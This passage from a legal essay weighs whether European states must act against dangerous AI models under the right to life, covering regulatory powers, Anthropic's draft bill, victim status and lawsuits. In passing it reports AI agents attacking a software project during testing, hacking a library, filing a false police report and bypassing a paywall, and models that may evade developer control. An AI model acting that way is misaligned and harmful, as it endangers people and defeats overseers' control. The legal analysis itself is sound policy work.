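| Require better safeguards | A specific fault that the developer can repair | Usually, if the developer hosts the model |
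| Limit access to approved users | A lethal ability that the safeguards do not reliably contain | Yes for misuse by strangers, much less for a model that misbehaves unprompted |
| Block release | The same evidence, if limited access would still be too dangerous | Yes for public misuse, but accidents inside the company remain possible |
| Order withdrawal | A present danger to life that no narrower step would remove | Quickly for a hosted model, hardly at all for published weights |
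| Secure the weights | A known flaw in the developer's security, or an attempted theft | Yes, until someone obtains a copy |

Officials do not have to work through the list in order. For example, if an AI agent has entered a hospital laboratory's network, they should warn the wards before questioning the developer.

A government needs little evidence to justify demanding information about a model or testing it, so a court would find it hard to excuse a government that did neither. But a government can also spend too long investigating without acting. In the Terra dei Fuochi, three parliamentary commissions heard evidence about the waste while people went on burning it. A state that tested a dangerous model every month and never acted on the results would be in much the same position.

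The time a repair takes often determines whether a stronger measure is necessary. OpenAI took about a week to correct the weakness that SecureBio had found, while Fable 5 was offline for eighteen days. If nobody outside the company knows how to get past a safeguard, officials could reasonably leave the model running during the repair. If the method is public and the model can help someone kill, they would have to consider suspending one feature or limiting access until the repair is ready. Withdrawing the whole model would be hard to justify if either of those measures would work.

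Limiting access does not always prevent harm, even when the approved user has good intentions. AISI was such a user, and Mythos 5 still attacked a real software project while AISI was testing it.

Customers would hardly notice an order to secure the weights, but it is last on the list because it intrudes furthest into the company. It lets the state decide which computers may hold a copy and which employees may use it. The state may also have to combine it with an order to withdraw the model, since someone could still steal the weights after the withdrawal.

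### Warning the people at risk

In *Öneryıldız*, the Court particularly emphasized the public's right to information. Turkey could not show that anyone had warned the people below the tip about the danger, but the judges added that a warning would not have been enough without practical measures. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court ordered Italy to set up a public information platform about the waste, develop a strategy for dealing with it, and establish independent monitoring.

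A warning is most useful to people who can act on it. A hospital that knows of an attack on laboratories can disconnect its own systems and arrange for another laboratory to run urgent tests. Parents and teachers who know that a chatbot has encouraged violent users can watch for signs of such encouragement. But if officials announced that a certain model could help a novice make a lethal virus, most people could do nothing about it, and an attacker would learn which model to use.

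In that case, it would make more sense to warn the developer and DNA suppliers first, and the public after the repair. It is much easier to defend keeping a method secret than concealing that a danger exists. Britain's NCSC confirmed in December that the weaknesses in cryptography were real without revealing how to exploit them. The Italian state kept an informer's statements about buried waste secret for sixteen years, and a government that did the same with a test report would find it very hard to explain why.

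### What the European Commission can do

The EU has the widest formal powers in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in three steps:

1. Under Article 91, the AI Office demands documents and information from the developer.
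2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel issues an alert about a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.
3. Under Article 93, if it finds a breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk, it can request that the developer comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may again hold a dialogue first. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

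Article 93 calls these measures requests, but refusing one can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Christoph puts that at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can't turn off a server in California itself, but it can use the threat of a fine to press the company to do so.

The AI Office does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model so far, though it may have demanded information without announcing it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and says the Office may use its formal powers if those talks are not sufficient. Starting with talks is sensible when a developer's paperwork needs improvement, but if a model posed a known danger to life, the Office would have to justify each week of talks. It could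 not blame the procedure for the delay, because the dialogues in Articles 92 and 93 are optional.

Two practical limits could matter in court. Christoph found the unit that oversees the most capable models small for its task, and he cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. Developers also have more time to bring older models into compliance, generally until August 2027 for those released before August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. GPT-4o, which the Tumbler Ridge shooter used, came out in 2024 and would have been in that group.

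Article 93 gives its powers to the Commission, not to national governments. A member state that learned of a dangerous model could pass its evidence to the Commission and press it to act, and a court could reasonably expect the state to do both.

### Britain's missing power to stop a model

Britain has one of the world's best public testing institutes, AISI, but no general power to act on its findings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block them, and that AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Computer Weekly reports that the regulators with no power to refuse a new AI product include Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

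The committee, made up of MPs and peers, published its full report on 14 September. The committee wants an AI Bill, a single regulator, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), it also wants to prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. That prohibition would go well beyond the operational duty because it would not depend on immediate danger.

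The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is less help to a claimant under Article 2 than its subject suggests. It concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, and its summary does not mention the right to life. A claimant could still use its finding that nobody can stop a release. After 14 September, ministers could not say they were unaware of that gap.

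A second committee described the gap in more detail two months later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten deficiencies in Britain's arrangements. They include no powers to restrict or halt deployment, no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting, and insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release", such as publishing weights.

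The report also points out that testing alone is not enough, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. If AISI found that a model gave novices effective help with a pathogen, but the developer trusted its filters and released the model anyway, no official would be responsible for stopping the release.

On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would partly address computer attacks. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to investigate AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, saying it would let the government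 inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used the developer's model.

Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers. She may be right, but for the purposes of Article 2 the clause seems too narrow. It deals with computer attacks, so it would do little about a model that helps someone make a biological virus or plan a shooting. It apparently gives no general power to halt a model either, since the business committee still listed that power as missing a month later.

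### Why ministers refused

In early September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea within days, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or other countries developed the same thing (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying the BBC).

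Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, had some sympathy with the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. He thinks a switch in one country would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of developers and the companies that run the infrastructure, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

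That autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but the law does not forbid training as such. Copyright law also does not stop people in Britain from using a model trained elsewhere.

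Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the fullest explanation on 6 December. He said that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and that a law that cut Britain off from them would be "counterproductive". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the same answer when an interviewer asked about compulsory independent testing. The day before, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had urged developers to allow such tests before release. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

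There is some evidence for Smith's worry about access. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no AI statute, so its 7% cannot be the result of one. Even if the AI Act explains the whole difference between the two figures, it affected about one release in 25. That is a real harm, especially to people who defend hospital networks, but a much smaller one than losing access to frontier models.

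Reynolds's argument also applies much better to a law that slows AI development than to a power to inspect one suspect model. His own government had tabled a clause on AI security seven weeks earlier. If Smith reads that clause correctly, ministers already accept that Britain can require tests from foreign developers without losing their products.

The government had two months to answer the human rights committee. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

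### Fifty lives or one

A state that creates a power to stop a model has to decide how much danger must exist before it can use that power. On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's proposal for the United States, a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a computer attack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

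Independent evaluators would assess the developers and their models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that no other agency or official could suspend it.

"Foreseeable, imminent" is close to "real and immediate", but Article 2 has no minimum number of victims. The Court set out the *Osman* test in a case about threats to one family, and it found a violation in *Mahmut Kaya* over the killing of one doctor. A state that waited until more than 50 people were in danger could therefore breach its duty to protect a smaller group or a single person.

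The draft would leave out the cases of 2024 and 2026. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured 27, so it would fall short of the threshold even if every injury was serious, and it fits none of the three scenarios. The authorities have linked one death to the attack on Synnovis. An AI agent that was about to disable a laboratory serving 20 critically ill patients would also fall short, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion.

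Anthropic has a reasonable argument for a high threshold. Suspending a model can disrupt the work of millions of people, and a fixed threshold makes it harder for a minister to punish a company out of spite. Having to persuade a judge would have given Anthropic the hearing it did not get in June. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

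The numbers come from California's AI laws, which use them mainly to determine which catastrophic risks developers must plan for and report. Using the same number as the condition for stopping a model is a very different choice. A company can reasonably concentrate its planning on disasters, but an official who knows that a particular model is about to get ten people killed should not have to show that more than 50 are in danger before stopping it.

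Other critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter *Transformer* argued that Anthropic's version made models much harder to block and set no standards for the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That would be especially damaging because the process for blocking a model apparently starts with their reports. In response, Anthropic admitted that the draft's wording on preemption (which other rules the bill would override) was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

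A Convention state could adopt a threshold of 50 for its strongest measure if it kept milder ones for smaller dangers. For example, a regulator might need a court order and evidence of a mass-casualty risk to withdraw a model, but could make the developer close an account or repair a filter if there were a credible danger to just one person. Judged by Article 2, Anthropic's draft is flawed because it would bar other agencies from suspending a model and offer no obvious substitute below the threshold. The AI Act has a milder version of the same problem. Its concept of systemic risk refers to large-scale harm, although the Commission can also act against a developer that breaks the rules.

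The 72-hour reporting deadline also seems too long for an imminent danger. An evaluator who finished on a Friday could report on Monday, and the department would still have to go to court. A better law would require evaluators to report imminent dangers immediately and allow a short suspension before the hearing.

### If the model runs abroad

The British government's objection to a kill switch is strongest when the attacker could be anywhere, as with a model that helps people break into hospital networks, and much weaker when the danger depends on somebody inside the country. A chatbot that encourages a teenager in Leeds to attack a school is dangerous because that teenager can talk to it. A national block would stop many users, though some determined ones would get around it. If hospitals themselves use an unreliable agent, a health ministry can tell them to stop, wherever the servers are.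 Under *Kotilainen*, a measure needs only a real prospect of reducing the harm, so evasion by some people would not justify a government in rejecting every national measure.

A national measure can also change what the developer does elsewhere, because a company threatened with losing a large market may prefer to repair its filter for everyone. The EU has more of this influence than Britain, which is one reason to coordinate. Britain plans to press for international rules when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the business committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety. Both are good ideas, but they cannot protect patients now because no treaty exists yet.

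### If anyone can download the model

Open weights are a harder problem. The business committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights, and that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach. A European state therefore has no power to stop developers from publishing many of these models.

A state can still protect the people and systems that an attacker would target. If a published model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, officials can get the flaws fixed and disconnect the most critical equipment from the internet. If the model can help someone make a virus, they can require DNA suppliers to check orders more carefully. They can also ask websites that host the model's weights to remove them, which would at least slow down people who do not already have a copy.

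A state can do better with a developer in its territory by requiring convincing evidence of safety before publication. The case for blocking a release is stronger for open weights than for a hosted model with the same ability, because a mistake with a hosted model can be reversed the next day. A court would be right to expect more caution from officials who knew they had only one chance to act.

### When stopping a model does harm

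Shutting down a useful system can also lead to deaths. Suppose a fault will take 18 days to repair, and there is a 2% chance that someone will exploit it to kill ten people before then. A complete shutdown would save 0.2 lives on average (0.02 × 10). Suppose also that hospitals save five lives a year by using the system to find weaknesses in their networks. Losing it for 18 days would lead to about 0.25 additional deaths (5 × 18/365), so the shutdown would do slightly more harm than good. If the government exempted hospitals, it would prevent most of those deaths and still keep the system away from nearly all potential attackers.

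These figures are invented, and officials in a real case would have to guess at most of them. But the example shows why a court would hesitate to require a complete shutdown when a narrower order was available. Officials also cannot assume that a shutdown is always the safe choice. It could suddenly deprive a hospital of a protective tool, and a patient harmed as a result might also have a complaint.

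The Convention also protects the developer's property and people's freedom to give and receive information, but a state may restrict both rights to protect life if the law provides for the restriction and it is proportionate. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the Court found a violation after a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites to block one website. Blocking a whole model because of one faulty feature would invite the same criticism. That criticism supports requiring precise orders with published reasons, but it is a poor argument against having the power to make orders.

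### Can a state rely on a power it never created?

Under the operational duty, a state can often defend a failure to act by showing that it lacked the legal power, because the duty covers only measures within the authorities' powers. But British officials who could not legally stop an AI system's release would still have to use any powers and influence the government did have, including asking the developer to wait and warning those at risk.

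The framework duty makes it much harder for a state to excuse inaction by saying its officials lacked the power to act, since under *Kurt* the law must give them adequate powers. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by keeping its officials powerless. Governments know how to create such powers. Finland licensed guns, and Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, pointed out that nobody in Britain would consider going without a medicines regulator.

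Ministers would answer that the Convention does not specify which AI law a parliament must pass. They could say that Britain protects people through AISI, existing regulators and better defences, and that a stronger law might leave it without the models those defences need. A court would probably respect that judgement as a reason not to slow AI development. It would be less sympathetic if the government had no power to make a developer hand over a test result, because that power imposes little burden.

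The government's record would also count against it. In July 2024 it told Parliament that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a dedicated AI bill. Between those dates, its own institute had seen models attack real targets, and two parliamentary committees had identified the missing powers. A state can change its mind about a promise, but a court would expect it to give reasons that addressed the danger in question.

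Even then, the claimant would have to show that the missing power might have made a difference. If the model ran in the United States and the attacker was in a third country, the government could reuse its argument against the kill switch as a defence on causation. The claimant would have a much stronger case if the model ran on British servers, if the danger came from a user in Britain, or if a British company was about to publish the weights.

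In the EU, this power exists, but member states have given it to the Commission. That transfer is unlikely to be a complete defence. In *Matthews v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the Court held that states remain responsible for securing Convention rights after they transfer powers to a European institution. A member state that knew a model was putting lives at risk would need to show that it had asked the Commission to use Article 93 and had done what it could at home while waiting for an answer.

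## Who could bring a claim

Article 34 of the Convention allows individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations to complain to the Court, but only if they claim to be victims of a violation themselves, a condition lawyers call victim status. Nobody can bring a case simply because a law or policy endangers the public, however good their evidence is.

The European Court of Human Rights explained the condition most fully in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a case about climate change. Climate change can harm almost anyone, as can a model on the internet, so the judges had to decide how to distinguish the people who could bring a claim from everyone else.

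### Relatives and survivors

Relatives of someone who has died have the best chance of having a claim heard. The dead man's widow and her wounded son brought *Osman*. If an AI agent disabled a hospital laboratory and a patient died, her husband could complain that the health ministry had known of the danger and done nothing. The Tumbler Ridge families would qualify too if Canada were a party to the Convention. Relatives could also complain about a poor investigation, because Article 2 requires an effective one when the authorities may be responsible for a death. A family with no access to test reports may have no other way to learn what officials knew.

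Relatives can still lose by applying too late, as did seven applicants in *Cannavacciuolo* who complained on behalf of dead family members. The Court decided that people in the area should have understood the danger by the end of 2013, when parliament released the informer's secret statements and the government named the first affected municipalities. That gave most of the seven until 30 June 2014, but they applied in October and November. The applicants whose complaints went ahead were all living residents.

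The limit was six months then and is four now. It normally runs from the final decision of the national courts or, if those courts offer no effective remedy, from the date when the applicant should have known of the problem. A family may not know for a long time that a model played a part in a death. After the attack on Synnovis, the hospital's trust took a year to confirm publicly that the delayed test had contributed to the patient's death. A family with serious suspicions should probably start a case in the national courts without waiting for proof.

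A survivor can rely on Article 2 if the danger came close enough to killing them. The Court considers whether a dangerous activity put the person's life at real and imminent risk, and whether their injuries appeared life-threatening at the time. If the activity is dangerous by nature, a person may qualify without being injured, as people who escaped a flood in Russia did. Someone shot in a school would clearly qualify. Thousands of patients lost appointments in the Synnovis attack, but probably only those who urgently needed treatment would qualify.

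### Why the Swiss women failed

People who have not yet been harmed face a much harder test. The Court normally examines a violation only after it has happened. A person who fears a future violation must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that it is likely to affect them personally, and even then the Court accepts such claims only in highly exceptional circumstances.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, four older women and an association complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They had strong evidence that heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. Three of the four submitted medical records and described how they struggled in the heat.

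The Court required individuals to show that climate change exposed them to severe effects and that there was a pressing need to protect them personally because reasonable measures to reduce the harm were missing or inadequate. The judges called this threshold "especially high", and belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough to meet it. None of the women had shown that she had a critical illness that the precautions available in Switzerland could not control. The fourth woman had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

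*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* argues that the judgment effectively excludes individuals. That seems right for climate change in a rich country, where most people can take precautions against the heat. But a hospital patient might meet both conditions if a dangerous model could disable a laboratory she depended on and no other laboratory could take over. A dissident whose address appears in encrypted messages, or a person whom a chatbot user has named as a target, would have an even clearer link to the danger.

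Claimants should still avoid the comparison with climate change if they can. The Court designed its two conditions for failures of general policy that affect an indefinite number of people. In *Cannavacciuolo*, which concerned pollution in a known area, residents did not have to prove they were more vulnerable than their neighbours. A claimant would therefore want to present a model as a specific hazard to particular people, which the *Osman* test also requires.

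### What the Court said about Article 2

The Swiss association won its case under Article 8, which protects private and family life, not under Article 2. The Court said Article 2 would apply to climate change only if there was a "real and imminent" risk to life. It used "real" to mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, and "imminent" to mean that the threat was close to the applicant both physically and in time.

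The judges were willing to read the phrase somewhat flexibly because the damage from climate change may be irreversible. For a person with victim status, a serious risk of a significant fall in life expectancy could be enough. But they found it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failures had such life-threatening consequences, and decided they did not need to answer that question.

They hesitated even though studies had attributed tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. No AI model has been linked to deaths on that scale. A claimant should therefore also rely on Article 8, which covers serious dangers to health that fall short of an imminent risk to life.

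A court would probably ask how directly the model could affect something that keeps the applicant alive, wherever the servers are, because a requirement of physical closeness fits software poorly.

### A member of the public

A claim by someone at no greater risk than anyone else would almost certainly fail, even with excellent evidence that AI could cause human extinction. In some earlier cases about legislation, the Court accepted claimants who belonged to an affected class and had a legitimate interest in ending the situation. It refused to do so for climate change because the class would have included almost everyone.

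The judges worried that such broad access would let people use the courts to change general policy, which is a job for parliaments. They also worried that a government could fail obviously and nobody would be able to complain. For climate change, they responded by letting associations sue. They have made no such allowance for AI, so there could be nobody able to bring a claim in Strasbourg over a threat to everyone. Even if someone could, a forecast of extinction would fail the rest of the *Osman* test.

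### Associations

An association has no life to lose, so it cannot be a victim under Article 2. It can only represent people who are. For climate cases, the Court requires that an association:

- is lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there
- has the defence of its members' or other affected people's human rights as a dedicated purpose
- is genuinely qualified and representative.

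The Swiss association had more than 2,000 female members, with an average age of 73, and its statute committed it to effective climate protection on their behalf. It did not have to show that any member could have brought a claim on her own. The Court also took into account that the Swiss courts had not heard the individual women's case.

The judges explained that climate litigation is complex and expensive, that climate change is a common concern of humankind, and that the generations who will suffer most are poorly represented today. A campaign group could say much the same about advanced AI. But states have signed treaties accepting that climate change is dangerous and promising to limit it, and no equivalent treaty covers extinction by AI.

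The Court has also refused to extend the exception to another environmental danger. In *Cannavacciuolo*, five associations asked to represent residents of the polluted area, where their founders and members lived. The Court rejected their request by six votes to one, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release (2025). The Court praised their work in exposing the dumping but held that the exception applied only to climate change. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) treats this restriction as one of the three most important aspects of the case.

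Strasbourg Observers (2025) points to the other exception, for victims too vulnerable to apply themselves. The Court once let an association complain on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu, a young man with no known relatives who had died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Unconscious patients without families might fit that exception, but most people a model endangers would not. A campaign group would usually do better to find a suitable patient, get her written authority and pay for her case.

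### Does an AI danger have an affected area?

Italian government directives listed the ninety municipalities of the Terra dei Fuochi, and the Court used that list to decide who could bring a claim. Nine applicants failed because they or their relatives had not lived in a listed municipality. Some of their homes were completely surrounded by listed municipalities, and a Senate committee had warned that pollution might affect unlisted places too. The Court said that the authorities were better placed to decide which areas were affected, and that the Court had too little evidence to conclude that the nine had lived in polluted areas.

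The nearest equivalent for AI is probably dependence on a particular system. If a model can disable a certain laboratory program, the "area" is the hospitals that use the program, and the people at risk are the patients who urgently need its results. If a chatbot user is planning an attack, the area might be the school the user has named. The risk from a model that helps someone make a contagious virus has no such boundary. People with weak immune systems would be in more danger, but the Swiss judgment suggests that belonging to that group would not be enough to bring a claim.

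If a health ministry had listed the hospitals that used the vulnerable program, their patients could cite the list, which could help them as much as an official list helped residents in Italy. Without one, each patient would have to find out what software her hospital ran. A government could therefore protect itself from claims by never making a list, and a court should be reluctant to reward that. The lack of a list might also be evidence that officials never looked into the danger.

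### When the developer is abroad

A state owes Convention duties to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means on its territory. A patient in Lyon is within France's jurisdiction even if the model that endangers her runs in Oregon. The model's location would limit what France could do about it, but she could still complain that France had done nothing.

She would have much more trouble complaining about another European state. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal blamed many governments for climate change. The Court held that they were not within the jurisdiction of the states other than Portugal. If a dangerous model came from a company in Berlin, the patient in Lyon could probably complain only about France, although Germany would have far more power over the company.

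France could not, however, excuse itself by blaming Germany or the United States. Switzerland had argued, in effect, that its emissions were too small to make a difference, and the Court answered with the same "real prospect" standard it had used in *Kotilainen*. That standard would also answer the British government's objection to a kill switch, unless a national measure would achieve nothing.

### National courts first

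Applicants must use any domestic remedy that could work in practice before going to the European Court of Human Rights. The six young people in Portugal had gone straight to the Court, which rejected their complaint about Portugal for that reason.

The Italian residents did not have to sue for damages first, because money would not have removed the waste. They also did not have to petition the environment ministry, which was free to do nothing, and Italy could not name anyone who had obtained protection by petitioning it. By the same reasoning, a patient would not have to seek compensation from a developer while its model still threatened her. But if a national court had the power to protect her, she would normally have to ask it for an urgent order first.

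In Britain, a claimant would use the Human Rights Act 1998, which allows people to sue public authorities for breaching their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act adopts the victim test in Article 34 of the Convention, so a campaign group that could not complain in Strasbourg could not use the Act either. Such a group can sometimes challenge a government decision on ordinary legal grounds, for example that a minister misread a statute. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can bring a human rights case without being a victim, as long as the breach has or would have a victim.

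The Act also does not treat a failure to introduce legislation as an unlawful act. A patient could sue a health department that had ignored a test report, but she could not use the Act to complain that Britain had no legal power to stop a model. She might have to take that complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### Could the Court stop a release?

The first applications in *Cannavacciuolo* dated from 2014, and the judgment came in January 2025. Claimants who win still have to wait for the state to comply. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with judgments, asked Switzerland for a further report in 2026 because the country had not done enough. Developers replace their models every few months, so a claimant who wanted to stop one would need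 a much faster decision.

The Court can order an interim measure under Rule 39 of its rules while a case is pending, and states must comply. The applicant must face an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right, meaning harm that money or a later judgment could not repair. Most of these orders stop a government from deporting someone to a country where they might be killed or tortured.

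*Evans v. the United Kingdom* is a more useful precedent for AI cases. Natallie Evans wanted to keep frozen embryos that a fertility clinic was about to destroy because her former partner had withdrawn his consent. While the Court considered her complaint, it asked the British government to make sure the clinic preserved them. She eventually lost, but without that request the clinic would have destroyed the embryos before the Court ruled.

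Publishing a model's weights is similarly irreversible, but Evans could show exactly what she would lose and when. A person who wanted to stop a release would have to show that it was likely to cause their death soon. An announced release date doesn't make a death imminent, so a claim against a planned release would usually fail the test. It might pass if attackers were already using a preview version against hospitals and the developer was about to give everyone the same ability.

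A claimant may not have time to ask for an order before a model is released. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra to test about three weeks before its release, and outsiders usually learn about a model's faults later than its testers do. Any order would also bind only a European government, not the developer.

### Suing the developer instead

A claimant suing a developer does not have to prove what a government knew. The claim can also produce evidence, as when a judge ordered OpenAI to release the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. European claimants would have to rely on national law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. Those rules provide compensation for harm but do not let anyone block the release of an AI system.

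Some claimants in the United States have asked for much more than compensation. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, all nonprofits, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that they want a judge to bar the five developers from building or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on that date. The order would also forbid AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own.

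The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying models that could cause a catastrophe
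- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

They also argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance.

The nonprofits first cite the Hugging Face incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents also tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall protecting vote counts in Georgia. The nonprofits also cite warnings from the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

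These groups can get into court much more easily than the Italian associations could. California law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and the state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to fight an unfair practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources in this way (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

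The order they want is much harder to justify. The part of the complaint about hacking has a fairly firm basis, because hacking is already illegal, but it supports an order to contain AI agents better, not a freeze on every more capable model. No law plainly prohibits the development of superintelligence. Hetzscholdt objects that the complaint treats developers' incomplete understanding of their models as an inability to control them. People also use medicines and aircraft without being able to predict everything about them. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means, and might block a safer model because it was better at mathematics.

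By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published five days later, reports no further step in the case.

A claim can affect a company before any ruling. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that the request is still pending. According to the same report, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. Developers also face legal risk if they slow down together. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to do so.

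In an earlier, narrower suit, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called for, including spending 20% of its resources on safety research. Hunt writes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he alleged defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. The suit does not appear to have interrupted ChatGPT's service in Hawaii.

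Hunt would have had little chance at the European Court of Human Rights, because the dangers he describes, such as lost jobs and the misuse of Hawaiian culture, do not threaten his life and affect Hawaii's whole population. He and the California nonprofits quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, though Hunt concedes that Altman was probably joking.

### A patient asks a court to block a model

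The facts of this claim are invented. Marta has leukaemia and needs platelet transfusions twice a week at a public hospital in an EU country. An American developer plans to release a hosted model, Model A, on 1 June. On 4 May the country's testing institute reports to the health ministry that testers without hacking experience used Model A, with its normal safeguards on, to shut down a copy of the hospital's laboratory software in 14 of 20 attempts. The ministry takes no action. A newspaper publishes the leaked report on 18 May.

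Marta should first write to the ministry and ask what it is doing. If the answer is nothing, she can ask a national court for an urgent order against the ministry. Nobody can seriously dispute what officials knew, because they had the report for two weeks before the leak. If the ministry questions whether the leaked copy is genuine, the court can ask for the original.

To establish victim status, she needs a letter from her doctor saying how long she can safely wait for a transfusion, and evidence that the hospital uses the software described in the report. The ministry will say that another hospital could treat her. That would be a strong answer, unless the other hospital uses the same software or is too far away for someone so ill.

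Immediacy is the hardest part. No attacker has targeted the hospital, and the public cannot use Model A yet. Marta can point out that criminals have attacked hospital laboratories before and that Model A would soon make such attacks easy for unskilled people. Under Lord Dyson's "present and continuing" reading, the danger might count as immediate from 1 June. Under the strict reading in *Hasani*, the court would want a sign that somebody was preparing an attack.

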